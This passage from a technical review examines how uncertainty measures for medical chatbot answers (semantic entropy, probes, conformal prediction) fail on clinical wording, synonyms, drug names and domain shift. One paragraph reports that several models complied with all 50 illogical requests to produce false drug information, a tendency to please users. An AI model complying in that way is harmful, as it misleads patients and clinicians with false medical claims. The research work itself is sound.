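| Answers over 60 characters | 36% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All, at a temperature of 0.2 | 51% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

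Semantic entropy did better than perplexity in every row, although the figures for very short answers have wide margins of error. It may have been helped by the researchers' decision to count a reply as wrong if two groups tied for largest. Ties are more likely when the answers are scattered, so some high-entropy questions automatically counted as errors. Stricter and looser rules for marking the largest group did not significantly change the AUROC.

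### What the specialists found

Three specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology reviewed 105 randomly chosen questions. For each question, they saw the exam's answer, the model's lowest-perplexity answer and all ten answers in their groups. They judged whether each group had a single meaning that no other group shared, and whether that meaning matched the exam's answer.

The 30% success rate reflects a strict standard, since one misplaced answer out of ten was enough to fail a question. Some of these failures would have little effect on the entropy. If the software puts one of ten equivalent answers in a group of its own, the entropy is 0.33 nats instead of zero.

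When the specialists marked the answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 and perplexity had one of 0.57. The groups stayed the same, so better grouping cannot explain semantic entropy's rise from 0.76. Much of its apparent weakness seems to come from the automatic marking, which relied on the same kind of entailment check as the grouping. When all ten of the model's answers fell into one group, the specialists accepted that group's meaning as correct 90% of the time.

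The figure of 0.97 may be too favourable. When all ten answers form one group, the lowest-perplexity answer belongs to it, so the two should be right equally often. Under automatic marking, both were correct in 86% of these cases, but the specialists accepted the group in 90% and the lowest-perplexity answer in only 57%. Either some groups mixed different meanings or the specialists applied different standards to the two. When the answers formed six groups, by contrast, the specialists accepted the lowest-perplexity answer half the time and never accepted the largest group. They could also see how scattered the answers were, which may have influenced their marks.

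The study traces part of the error to the software that compares wordings, but it does not show how much the bad grouping worsens the results. To find out, specialists would have to regroup the answers and the researchers would have to recompute the entropy, and the paper reports no such test.

### False alarms and missed errors

Suppose a model answers a question about a patient with chest pain ten times. Four answers are "myocardial infarction", three are "heart attack" and three are "MI". All ten name the same condition, so the entropy should be zero. If the software keeps the three wordings apart, the entropy is

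$$-(0.4\log 0.4 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.3\log 0.3) = 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

The model is consistent, but the score flags its answer. This is a false alarm.

Now suppose that six answers to another question are "hypokalaemia" (low blood potassium) and four are "hyperkalaemia" (high blood potassium). Counted as separate meanings, they give an entropy of 0.67. If the software merges them because the words look alike, the entropy drops to zero and hides the disagreement. Missing it could be dangerous, because extra potassium treats the first condition but can stop the heart in the second.

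Splitting a group can never lower the entropy, and merging two groups can never raise it. If the software treats every wording as a separate meaning, the score is the true entropy plus a term for the variety of wordings within each meaning $c$:

$$H(\text{wordings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_c p_c\, H(\text{wordings within } c)$$

In the heart attack example, the first term is zero and the second is 1.09. If the second term were the same for every question, it would raise all the scores equally and leave the AUROC unchanged. This may be one reason why semantic entropy can work despite poor grouping. But the second term varies, because some conditions have many names and others only one. If each wording counts as a separate meaning, the heart attack answers, which differ only in wording, score higher than the real disagreement about potassium. Any general rise in the scores also causes more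 false alarms at a fixed cut-off, even if the ranking stays the same.

### Synonyms and near-identical names

The best direct measurements of this problem come from a study of a different subject. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested whether models change a diagnosis when a patient insists on a wrong one. To count the changes, they needed software that could tell a new diagnosis from a new name for the old one. They compared encoders, the tools that produce embeddings, by measuring how far apart each one places two names:

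| Pair | Same condition? | BioBERT | BioClinical ModernBERT | SapBERT | CODER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction / heart attack | Yes | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.222 | 0.148 |
| Influenza / flu | Yes | 0.553 | 0.508 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Hypertension / high blood pressure | Yes | 0.228 | 0.346 | 0.105 | 0.062 |
| Hypertension / hypotension | No | 0.524 | 0.375 | 0.537 | 0.190 |
| Type 2 / type 1 diabetes mellitus | No | 0.258 | 0.101 | 0.204 | 0.203 |
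| Carpal / cubital tunnel syndrome | No | 0.193 | 0.168 | 0.170 | 0.115 |

All four encoders had biomedical training, but BioBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT often put different conditions closer together than synonyms. For BioClinical ModernBERT, "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" were much closer than "influenza" and "flu". Manoranjan and colleagues compared each of four synonym pairs with each of six pairs of related but different conditions. SapBERT and CODER, which had learned from lists of medical synonyms, put the synonyms closer together in 21 of the 24 comparisons, while the other two did so in only 8.

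Even with CODER, no cut-off separated every synonym pair from every pair of different conditions. The researchers chose 0.15 because it accepted all four synonym pairs, but it also accepted carpal and cubital tunnel syndrome, which affect different nerves. A cut-off of 0.10 would exclude all six pairs of different conditions, but it would also separate "heart attack" from "myocardial infarction". The test used only 17 hand-picked pairs, so it cannot measure how often either kind of mistake occurs.

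Language models that judge meaning also have trouble with synonyms. *MedFact* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking in Chinese, lists failing to match formal medical terms with their common names as one of three main types of error.

Some drug names are similar enough to also confuse people. Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names* (2024) gives the examples of Klonopin (a seizure drug) and clonidine (a blood pressure drug), and of Lamisil (an antifungal) and Lamictal (an epilepsy drug and mood stabiliser). Software that compares spellings could easily merge either pair.

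### Abbreviations, doses and negation

An abbreviation can cause both kinds of mistake. "MI" usually stands for myocardial infarction, but it can also mean mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. Grouping software reads the question along with each answer, which often settles the meaning. The question may not settle it if the patient has a new heart murmur after chest pain, because a heart attack can cause the valve to leak. *GAPS* (2025), a test set for medical AI, includes versions of its questions with abbreviations and everyday phrases, such as "NSTEMI" for a type of heart attack and "kidneys not great" for reduced kidney function. A similar set of paired answers would show how well grouping software handles such wording.

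Doses combine the same two problems. "Digoxin 250 micrograms" and "digoxin 0.25 mg" look different but are the same dose, while "digoxin 2.5 mg" is ten times as much and differs from "digoxin 0.25 mg" only in the position of the decimal point. Hoche and colleagues did not test doses separately, but embeddings that barely change when the key fact changes could easily fail to distinguish a wrong dose from the right one. Converting every dose to the same unit before comparing answers would prevent some of these mistakes.

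Negation can reverse a meaning with a single letter, as in "febrile" (having a fever) and "afebrile" (having none). "Afebrile" and "no fever" share no words but mean the same thing. Strong language models seem to handle negation better than synonyms. In the study of clinical summaries by Du and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was most reliable on conditions that a text ruled out.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) includes a similar example. GPT-5.4-mini had to judge whether a medical review supported the claim that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten acute rhinosinusitis in children. The model correctly identified that the review had found no benefit from antibiotics, but it rejected the claim partly because the review used the terms "common cold" and "acute purulent rhinitis", which two doctors accepted as close enough to acute rhinosinusitis.

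### Brand names and generic names

Drug names are a convenient test of synonyms because a brand name and a generic name can refer to the same medicine, and chatbots use both. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, found 1,718 answers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Of these, 24% used only the generic name, 20% used only the brand name Vyvanse and 56% used both. The brand name appeared in 85% of answers to users asking for themselves and 67% of answers to clinicians. For the antidepressant sertraline, fewer than 1% of answers used only the brand name Zoloft. These counts suggest that the risk of answers splitting between names varies greatly from drug to drug, but they combine answers to many questions, so they do not show how often ten answers to one question would split.

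The name in the question can also affect whether the model answers correctly. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names in 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions. They took the names from RxNorm, a US database of drugs. Doctors reviewed the questions and removed those in which the swap changed the meaning, for example because the brand was a skin cream and the patient needed an injection. The table gives the average accuracy over the two question sets:

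| Model | Original names | Brand names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 89.4% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

Accuracy fell by about 4% on average. Some scores look odd, such as GPT-3.5's 97%, which is well above GPT-4o's, but nearly every model lost accuracy. Two versions of Llama 3 8B with extra medical training lost 14 and 15 points, compared with 7 for the original model, so part of their advantage on the exam questions depended on familiar wording.

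The larger models matched brand and generic names with over 97% accuracy when asked directly. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions from their training text. Of the MedQA test questions, 99% overlapped with Dolma, a large public collection of training text, compared with 34% for MedMCQA. But accuracy fell more on MedMCQA. Memorisation may have limited the fall on MedQA if a model could still recognise a question after one name changed. Another explanation is that brand names are rarer. The median generic name in the study occurred 136,682 times in Dolma, and the median brand name 698 times.

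Later studies also found that models recognise drug names well but do not always apply this information in their answers. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model* found that a language model recognised 95% of 2,141 drug trade names, in some cases by giving the generic name. *When helpfulness backfires* tested five models that could match brand and generic names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still complied with all 50 illogical requests for false information about such pairs. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but rejected only 21. The result shows that a model can match two equivalent names and still fail to give a sensible answer about them, though it mainly concerns a tendency to please the user.

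Recognising a drug without its name is harder still. In tests for *TxAgent* (2025), GPT-4o identified 55.8% of drugs from detailed descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B identified 23.6%. Grouping software must make a similar match when one answer names a drug and another only describes it.

Better grouping would not fix the errors that Gallifant and colleagues found, because they occur before there are answers to group. If a brand name leads the model to the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero. Asking the question in two different ways can reveal some of these errors. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) did this with 1,664 questions about patient records. After a cancer specialist reviewed the results, 35 pairs still had one right and one wrong answer, and in 16 of these the error was clinically significant.

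### Rare terms and tokenisation

Software that has learned the official name of a rare condition may not recognise its other names. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* describes a language model trained to link terms to entries in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of disease features. A version trained only on the official names linked 11.2% of the synonyms correctly. After training on half of the listed synonyms, the model linked 92.7% of the others correctly. But this version was correct for only 24.8% of synonyms from another medical vocabulary and 23.1% of everyday descriptions, so training on a list of synonyms helps much less with wording from other sources.

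Portelli, Scaboro and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing over Long Tail Concepts for Medical Term Normalization*, found a similar weakness in software that converts patients' descriptions of side effects into standard terms, such as "zap me of all energy" into "asthenia". When the right term was missing from the training examples, models trained in the ordinary way were less than 20% accurate on all three datasets, and PubMedBERT, a biomedical language model, got none right. Training PubMedBERT on the whole dictionary of terms beforehand raised its accuracy on these terms to about 40%.

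Rare medical terms such as "phaeochromocytoma" often split into several tokens, so a model sees them in fragments. The available evidence suggests that a model's difficulty with a term depends more on how often it has seen the term than on this splitting. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What's in a Name?* using drug names, whose endings often indicate the type of drug. They invented names such as "dimicillin", which has the ending of the penicillin antibiotics. Across ten models, invented names with real endings were more likely to be accepted as real drugs than names with meaningless endings. When the models accepted a false name, most of their answers expressed no doubt.

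Relying on name endings can also lead a model to confuse real drugs. Mo and colleagues report that OLMo 3, an open model, described antazoline, an antihistamine, as if it worked like naphazoline, a decongestant. According to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), OLMo 3 showed little sign of specific knowledge for 51–59% of the drugs in the study and appeared to depend on the ending for another 12–18%.

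Mo and colleagues found no significant link between this reliance on endings and how the tokenizer split the name. The more often a drug appeared in OLMo 3's training text, the more the model's response depended on the whole name, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.19). The study measured what the models relied on, not whether splitting a name made their answers less accurate, so it does not rule out other harm from tokenisation.

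*Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* provides further indirect evidence. A specialised model had an F1 score of 0.855, where 1 means it found every misspelling without a false alarm. A version with additional letter-by-letter input scored 0.831, so the extra input did not help overall. GPT-4o scored 0.721. Longer names were easier to classify in one test set and harder in the other, which is also evidence against a simple penalty for long words.

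Tokenisation can still distort a score without harming the model. Suppose a model gives a drug name a probability of about 0.3. If the name is one token, its average negative log-probability is 1.20. If the name splits into five tokens, the model may be unsure only of the first, giving it a probability of 0.3 and each of the other four 0.99. The average then drops to 0.25, so perplexity makes the model look much more certain of the name when it is split. Discrete semantic entropy avoids this distortion because it only counts answers.

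### Better ways to compare answers

Some clinical systems still group answers by entailment alone. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) merges two diagnoses if an entailment model gives a probability of at least 0.7 in both directions. A higher threshold would separate more synonyms, while a lower one would merge more diagnoses of different conditions. The framework also divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups, so an even split between two diagnoses gets the same score as ten different diagnoses.

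A strong language model is the most flexible alternative because it can compare whole sentences in context. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* measured how well GPT-5.4-mini agreed with doctors, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In checking whether a text contained a given fact, the model's agreement with the doctors was 0.70, and the doctors' agreement with one another was 0.66. In checking claims against a medical review, the figures were 0.51 and 0.52. More reasoning did not reliably help and sometimes made the judgements much worse. The model still missed clinical synonyms. Checking whether a text supports a fact also differs somewhat from grouping short answers.

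Automatic marking in the Finnish study also needed correction. The cancer specialist reviewed 78 answers that the software had marked wrong, and found that 15 were right and another 15 had clinically insignificant errors. Researchers who test an uncertainty measure against such marks may count some marking errors as failures of the measure, as seems to have happened in the women's health study.

A database of medical terms is easier to check. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) combines many medical vocabularies and links the different names for each concept, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" lead to the same entry. Manoranjan and colleagues looked up each diagnosis in UMLS first and used CODER only for names that were missing. On MedQA cases, they could settle 81–92% of the comparisons with UMLS for eight of the nine models and 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On DiagnosisArena,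 a set of harder case reports, they could settle only 31–80% this way because the diagnoses were more specific. For example, UMLS has no entry for "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due to Fusobacterium species".

The second step mattered most for models with unusual wording. If the researchers had compared the missing names as plain text, GPT-5.6 Luna would have appeared to change its diagnosis 22.2 percentage points more often on DiagnosisArena. For most other models, the difference was at most 2.6 points. CODER correctly separated rewordings from real changes in all 30 pairs of names checked from GPT-5.6 Luna. Such a two-step method suits diagnoses and drug names, but it cannot compare treatment plans, doses or negated sentences on its own.

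Clinicians can correct what the software misses, but they cannot regroup ten answers every time someone asks a question. They can instead prepare a list of synonyms in advance. *ClinicalMC* (2026), a test of clinical decisions, took synonyms from a medical text collection and from the largest model in each of ten families, and three clinicians then corrected the combined list.

Clinicians also need to decide how much detail matters. In their follow-up study, Testoni and Calixto told a language model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and did not validate the groups on a large scale. This grouping rule may suit a question about which type of medicine to use, but for high blood pressure in pregnancy it could merge labetalol, a common first choice, with atenolol, another beta blocker that doctors generally avoid in pregnancy.

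## Labels from general text applied to clinical text

Much of the software that measures uncertainty depends on labelled examples, and most of these come from general text such as photo captions and trivia questions. Entailment tools learn from pairs of sentences whose relation people have labelled, and detectors of wrong answers learn from answers marked right or wrong. Semantic entropy can be computed without marked answers, but choosing the threshold above which the system should withhold an answer or call a doctor still requires some.

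Domain shift is a difference between the text the labels came from and the text in use. On clinical text, an entailment tool may lack the vocabulary, and a detector may rely on quirks of its training questions. A threshold may suit easier questions than the ones patients ask.

### Sentence pairs labelled by doctors

In *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, Romanov and Shivade (2018) measured how much worse entailment tools performed on clinical text, before large language models became the usual tools for the task. They built MedNLI, a set of 14,049 sentence pairs modelled on a general set called SNLI. For SNLI, people read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo (labelled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

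For MedNLI, four clinicians did the same with sentences from the medical histories in MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified hospital records. The instructions gave three examples for "Patient has type II diabetes": "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" (true), "Patient has hypertension" (possible) and "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications" (false).

Romanov and Shivade trained three models of the time on MedNLI, on SNLI, and on five kinds of writing from MultiNLI, a general set that includes fiction and telephone conversations. They tested all of them on MedNLI, where guessing would give 33%:

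| Model | Trained on MedNLI | Trained on SNLI only | Trained on MultiNLI only | Best result with general pairs first, then MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 70.2% | 48.4% | 44.5–48.6% | 72.6% |
| InferSent | 73.5% | 49.3% | 44.4–47.9% | 74.4% |
| ESIM | 73.1% | 50.3% | 46.9–51.7% | 73.4% |

Models trained only on pairs from general text scored 21 to 29 percentage points lower than models trained on MedNLI. Transfer learning, with training on general pairs first and MedNLI second, added at most 2.4 points.

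Unlabelled clinical text helped about as much. These models represented each word by an embedding, and embeddings learned from the MIMIC-III notes added 1.1 to 2.3 points. InferSent gained 3.1 points when its embeddings were learned first from Wikipedia and then from the notes. Research abstracts contained almost three times as much text as the notes, but embeddings learned from them added at most 0.6 points, which suggests that hospital shorthand differs from the language of medical research.

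Medical knowledge from the UMLS database of terms did little to improve accuracy. Moving the embeddings of linked concepts closer together lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.7 points. Giving the model the number of links separating two concepts raised it by 0.3 points at best. One reason may be that few MedNLI pairs contain directly linked concepts, so most inferences take several steps.

The models' typical errors involved numbers, abbreviations, negation and everyday knowledge:

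| Sentence from the record | Clinician's sentence | Correct label | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBC 12, Hct 41. | WBC slightly elevated | Entailment | Contradiction |
| No CP or fevers. | Patient has no angina | Entailment | Neutral |
| Head CT was negative for bleed. | The patient has intracranial hemorrhage | Contradiction | Neutral |
| The infant emerged with spontaneous cry. | The infant was still born. | Contradiction | Entailment |

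A model has to interpret "WBC" as the white blood cell count and 12 as slightly high to label the first pair correctly. For the second pair, it has to interpret "CP" as chest pain.

Most errors confused entailment with neutral, the distinction that decides whether semantic entropy puts two answers in the same group.

A classifier that saw only the clinicians' sentences in MedNLI, without the records, still reached an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.67 on SNLI. The clinicians' wording therefore made many labels predictable, a problem that *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) discusses. A model trained on these pairs may have learned the four clinicians' writing habits as well as some medical knowledge.

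### Current models on clinical pairs

Large language models now do much better on MedNLI without training on its pairs. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested 56 models. In one run on the English pairs, GPT-5-mini scored 88.4%, GPT-4.1 88.0% and GPT-4o 82.2%. *HealMed* (2026) tested newer models on a smaller sample. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 91.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3%. Its percentages imply a sample of about 150 pairs, so a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance.

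These scores may be close to the ceiling, because the best models now match the MedNLI labels at least as often as a second doctor did in a pilot for the dataset. In that pilot, one doctor labelled pairs that another had written, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. With three equally common labels, that corresponds to agreement on about 85% of pairs.

The improvement does not extend to every model. *Reflection- and Curriculum-Based Instruction Tuning for Diabetes-Specialized Large Language Models* reports MedNLI scores between 13% and 55% for six open medical models. Four scored below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable label. Scores also vary with language. In *HealMed*, Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.3% in English and 30.7% in Zulu, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.3% and 81.3%.

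Training on MedNLI also does not guarantee good judgement on a related task. *MedCite* (2025) compared models' and doctors' judgements of whether a cited source supports a medical statement. A model trained on MedNLI correlated only weakly with the doctors (0.26 on one measure and 0.19 on another), while general models such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral agreed with them best. A strong general model is therefore a better choice today for grouping clinical answers than a small entailment tool, even one trained on medical labels.

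### Detectors of wrong answers

Detectors of wrong answers, often called probes, read a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes while processing text. To train a probe, researchers have the model answer questions, record the hidden state $h$ for each answer and mark the answer right or wrong. They then fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that this formula gives high values for wrong answers and low values for right ones:

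$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

This procedure can give weight to features that are not signs of error. If most of the hard questions in the training set are about dates, a probe that responds to dates will do well on that set but fail on questions about drugs.

The trained classifier in the *Nature* study, which scored below semantic entropy with a mean AUROC of 0.687, was a probe of this kind. It did even worse when OATML tested it on a different question set from the one used for training. *Semantic Entropy Probes* reports a similar weakness. Probes trained on right and wrong answers often did best on questions like those in their training set, but probes trained to predict semantic entropy did better on other sets. The entropy probes also need no human marking, since software can compute the entropy for any question, though errors in grouping the answers would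 carry over into the training.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated the ways in which medical text might differ from a probe's training data. They took 500 MedQA questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them as textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They gave four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters each question with an answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They trained the main probe for each model on 400 of the questions in textbook style.

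On the other 100 questions in the same style, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.775. Each change lowered it by a different amount:

| What changed | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Source of the questions: medical part of MMLU | 0.12 |
| Source of the questions: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes' AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, hardly better than chance, although MedQA and MedMCQA are both medical exams. To test whether the question format was the cause, Mishra and colleagues had 100 MedMCQA questions rewritten as case descriptions like those in MedQA, but the AUROC stayed at 0.56. Writing style and specialty did not explain the loss either, even together. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the exam writers construct wrong options, but they did not test this directly.

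Clinical shorthand was the hardest style for all four models. Training the probes on all four styles instead of one, with no more questions in total, recovered an average of 0.06 AUROC across the other three styles. On clinical shorthand, the gain was about 0.12 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.13 for Llama 3 8B. Even a modest number of labels in the right style can help.

The probes had a small advantage over methods without labels, and it was clear only on the two smaller models. On the two larger models, P(True), in which the model itself judges the answer, scored within 0.01 of the probe. P(True) scores also fell less when the style changed.

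All the wrong answers in this experiment were exam options, which exam writers design to look plausible, or rewordings of them. A model's own mistakes may produce different activations. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.86 for probes on four open models across several sets of medical questions.

### Evidence that general labels can carry over

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found no loss in performance when they moved a detector from general to medical text. Their probes score every token as the model writes, so they can mark an invented name, date or citation in a long answer. To label the training data, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or citation and recorded whether it found support. The training set contained about 25,000 answers, mostly to general requests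 for detailed facts.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on both general requests and HealthBench, whose medical conversations it was not trained on. The AUROC of semantic entropy, in a version for long text, fell from 0.71 to 0.60. The trained probe transferred to medical conversations better than the measure that needs no training, the reverse of the *Nature* result.

Several features of the experiment made the move from general to clinical text easier. The general requests included some biology, such as the molecular mechanisms of viral DNA replication. The same automatic procedure labelled both the training and test answers, so a probe could score higher by learning the procedure's mistakes. A human annotator who checked 50 items agreed with 84% of the labels.

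The probes are also designed to detect invented items, but many medical errors don't involve any, such as recommending a real drug for the wrong disease. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the probes don't mainly target such errors. On HealthBench, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine items, the probe detected 65% of the invented ones, which they consider too few for practical use.

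Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that a thousand graded answers were enough to produce uncertainty estimates that beat the baseline methods and generalised well. They also trained a small set of weights added to the language model, because training only a classifier on top of a fixed model did not work well enough. The *Nature* classifier had fewer labels and left the model fixed, which may partly explain its poor results.

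Other detectors have also worked on datasets they were not trained on. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a probe that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. After training on TriviaQA, it outperformed competing methods on other question sets, except the mathematics set GSM8K. Liu and colleagues found that their probe for vague medical questions also worked on MedExQA, which they had kept out of its training, and that a small fraction of the training data was enough. However, the vague questions were made by rewriting, so the probe may have learned signs of the rewriting that real patients' questions would lack.

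A close match between training and test data in the type of text and the type of error seems to matter more than whether the labels are medical, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Obeso and colleagues trained on long, varied answers and tested on long answers. When they trained only on short trivia answers, the AUROC on long ones was about 0.10 lower, however many examples they added. Mishra and colleagues trained on a single exam with 400 questions. A developer can check how well the data match only with some marked answers from the intended setting.

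### Medical pretraining and uncertainty training

Unlabeled medical text is easier to obtain than marked answers, and developers often continue a model's pretraining on it. A model that predicts medical language well will tend to concentrate its probability on one answer. This could conflict with training for good uncertainty estimates, which is meant to keep some probability on valid alternatives.

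Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models?*, tested whether domain-specific pretraining can be combined with uncertainty-aware methods. They compared BERT, a small general language model, with BioBERT, which has additional biomedical pretraining, and did the same with a French pair. They trained a classifier on each model, with and without DropConnect. DropConnect randomly switches off some of the classifier's weights, so repeated runs on the same text give varying predictions, which the software combines.

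Their tests covered six classification tasks. The table gives the AUROC of the entropy for each:

| Task | Neither | Medical pretraining | DropConnect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition described in an abstract | 0.625 | 0.648 | 0.624 | 0.673 |
| MedNLI | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.740 | 0.770 |
| Smoking status in a discharge record | 0.758 | 0.716 | 0.742 | 0.748 |
| Intent of a spoken prescription (French) | 0.654 | 0.872 | 0.651 | 0.858 |
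| Number of right options in an exam question (French) | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.682 |
| Specialty of an abstract (French) | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.650 | 0.648 |

The combination had the highest average, 0.73, compared with 0.68 when neither method was used. But much of that gain came from the prescription task. Without that task, either method alone made almost no difference on average, and the two together added about 0.02. On smoking status, the plain model was best.

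Medical pretraining mainly improved accuracy, while DropConnect mainly improved calibration, so the two are compatible. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the task matters much more than either choice. Their models were small classifiers with fixed sets of labels, so the result may not hold for chatbots that write free text. The result is still consistent with the mixed results Testoni and Calixto got from biomedical language models.

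### Thresholds

A score can keep its ranking under domain shift and still need a new threshold. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across writing styles. The raw scores were also poor as probabilities, with an average ECE of 0.34, which a correction fitted to labelled examples reduced to 0.14. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which tests detectors that read another model's output, finds that the default threshold fits worse on new data. It recommends that users set their own threshold if their error rates differ from the training data's.

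One threshold may not suit every diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov et al., 2025) tested a model that assigned the 50 most common diagnosis codes to hospital records and could withhold individual codes when it was unsure. Withholding the least certain 10% improved the F1 score, but withholding more lowered it sharply. The probabilities were not well calibrated for each code, so a single threshold threw out too many correct codes for some diagnoses.

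Conformal prediction, which Testoni and Calixto used to produce shortlists of exam options, can set a threshold with a guarantee. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) also applies it to exam-style questions. A version with 99 calibration questions and a target of 90% works as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to every option of the 99 questions, whose right answers are known.
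2. For each question, the software computes a score, 1 minus the probability of the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
3. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 90th as the threshold. Suppose this is 0.80.
4. For a new question, it lists every option whose own score is at most 0.80, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

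If the model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to the four options of a new question, the shortlist contains the first two. A longer shortlist indicates more uncertainty.

In general, with $n$ calibration questions and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in the sorted list. The shortlist $C(x)$ then contains the right answer $y$ with a probability of at least the target:

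$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The proof works for a model of any quality, as long as the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions. This means that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely, as when they are all drawn at random from the same pool. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the right answer on the shortlist.

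Without exchangeability, this argument fails. Suppose a hospital calibrates the system above on trivia, where the system gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.20 on 90% of questions. If it does so on only 70% of the hospital's clinical questions, the shortlists will miss the right answer 30% of the time. Nothing in the output would reveal the problem, because the shortlists may still be short and look confident.

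*SConU* (2025) demonstrates this failure with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many disciplines. When the calibration questions came from one discipline and the test questions from another, the error rate went well above the chosen limit of 28%. The paper also reports error rates above the limit when both sets came from the same subject. Calibrating on medical questions therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the error rate will stay within the limit. Exam questions usually supply the facts needed for an answer, but patients often leave them out, so exam questions and patients' questions are unlikely to be exchangeable.

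The guarantee also covers only the average. If 90% of a clinic's questions concern cardiology and 10% neurology, the shortlists could contain the right answer for 95% of the cardiology questions and only 45% of the neurology ones and still meet a target of 90%. Calibrating each specialty separately would fix this, but each would need its own marked answers.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) lists earlier medical applications, including one by Ke and colleagues that used small Llama and Qwen models on MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU. These are exams that come with answer keys, whereas a clinician has to write the answer key for a real consultation.

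### Why clinical labels are scarce

Privacy is the first obstacle. Members of the public labeled SNLI's sentences online, but access rules that protect patient data prevent them from doing the same for hospital notes. Romanov and Shivade could release MedNLI only to people with certified access to MIMIC-III. Removing names and dates also damages the text, and the researchers discarded sentences that had lost so much that the doctors could infer nothing from them.

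Clinical datasets take experts a long time to produce. The four clinicians needed six weeks to write sentences for 4,683 extracts from patient records. *HealMed* took 23 medical experts two years, mostly to check and correct translations of 1,000 examples into eight languages. Even then, the project could not recruit enough clinicians to assess the models' answers in every language.

A language model can mark answers more cheaply than doctors can, but its marks may differ from theirs. For *HealMed*, experts and a language model both scored 45 answers in each of three languages, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their scores were within one point of each other for 96% of the Thai answers and 89% of the Chinese ones, but only 64% of the Japanese ones. The model was stricter than the experts in Chinese and Japanese, so a threshold set with its marks would reflect that strictness.

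Doctors also disagree with each other. In the MedNLI pilot, most disagreements were over whether a sentence was definitely or only possibly true. One doctor would judge by what is usually true, while the other would think of exceptions, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant. Romanov and Shivade had the time and money to collect only one label per pair for the final dataset, so users cannot tell which labels a second doctor would dispute.

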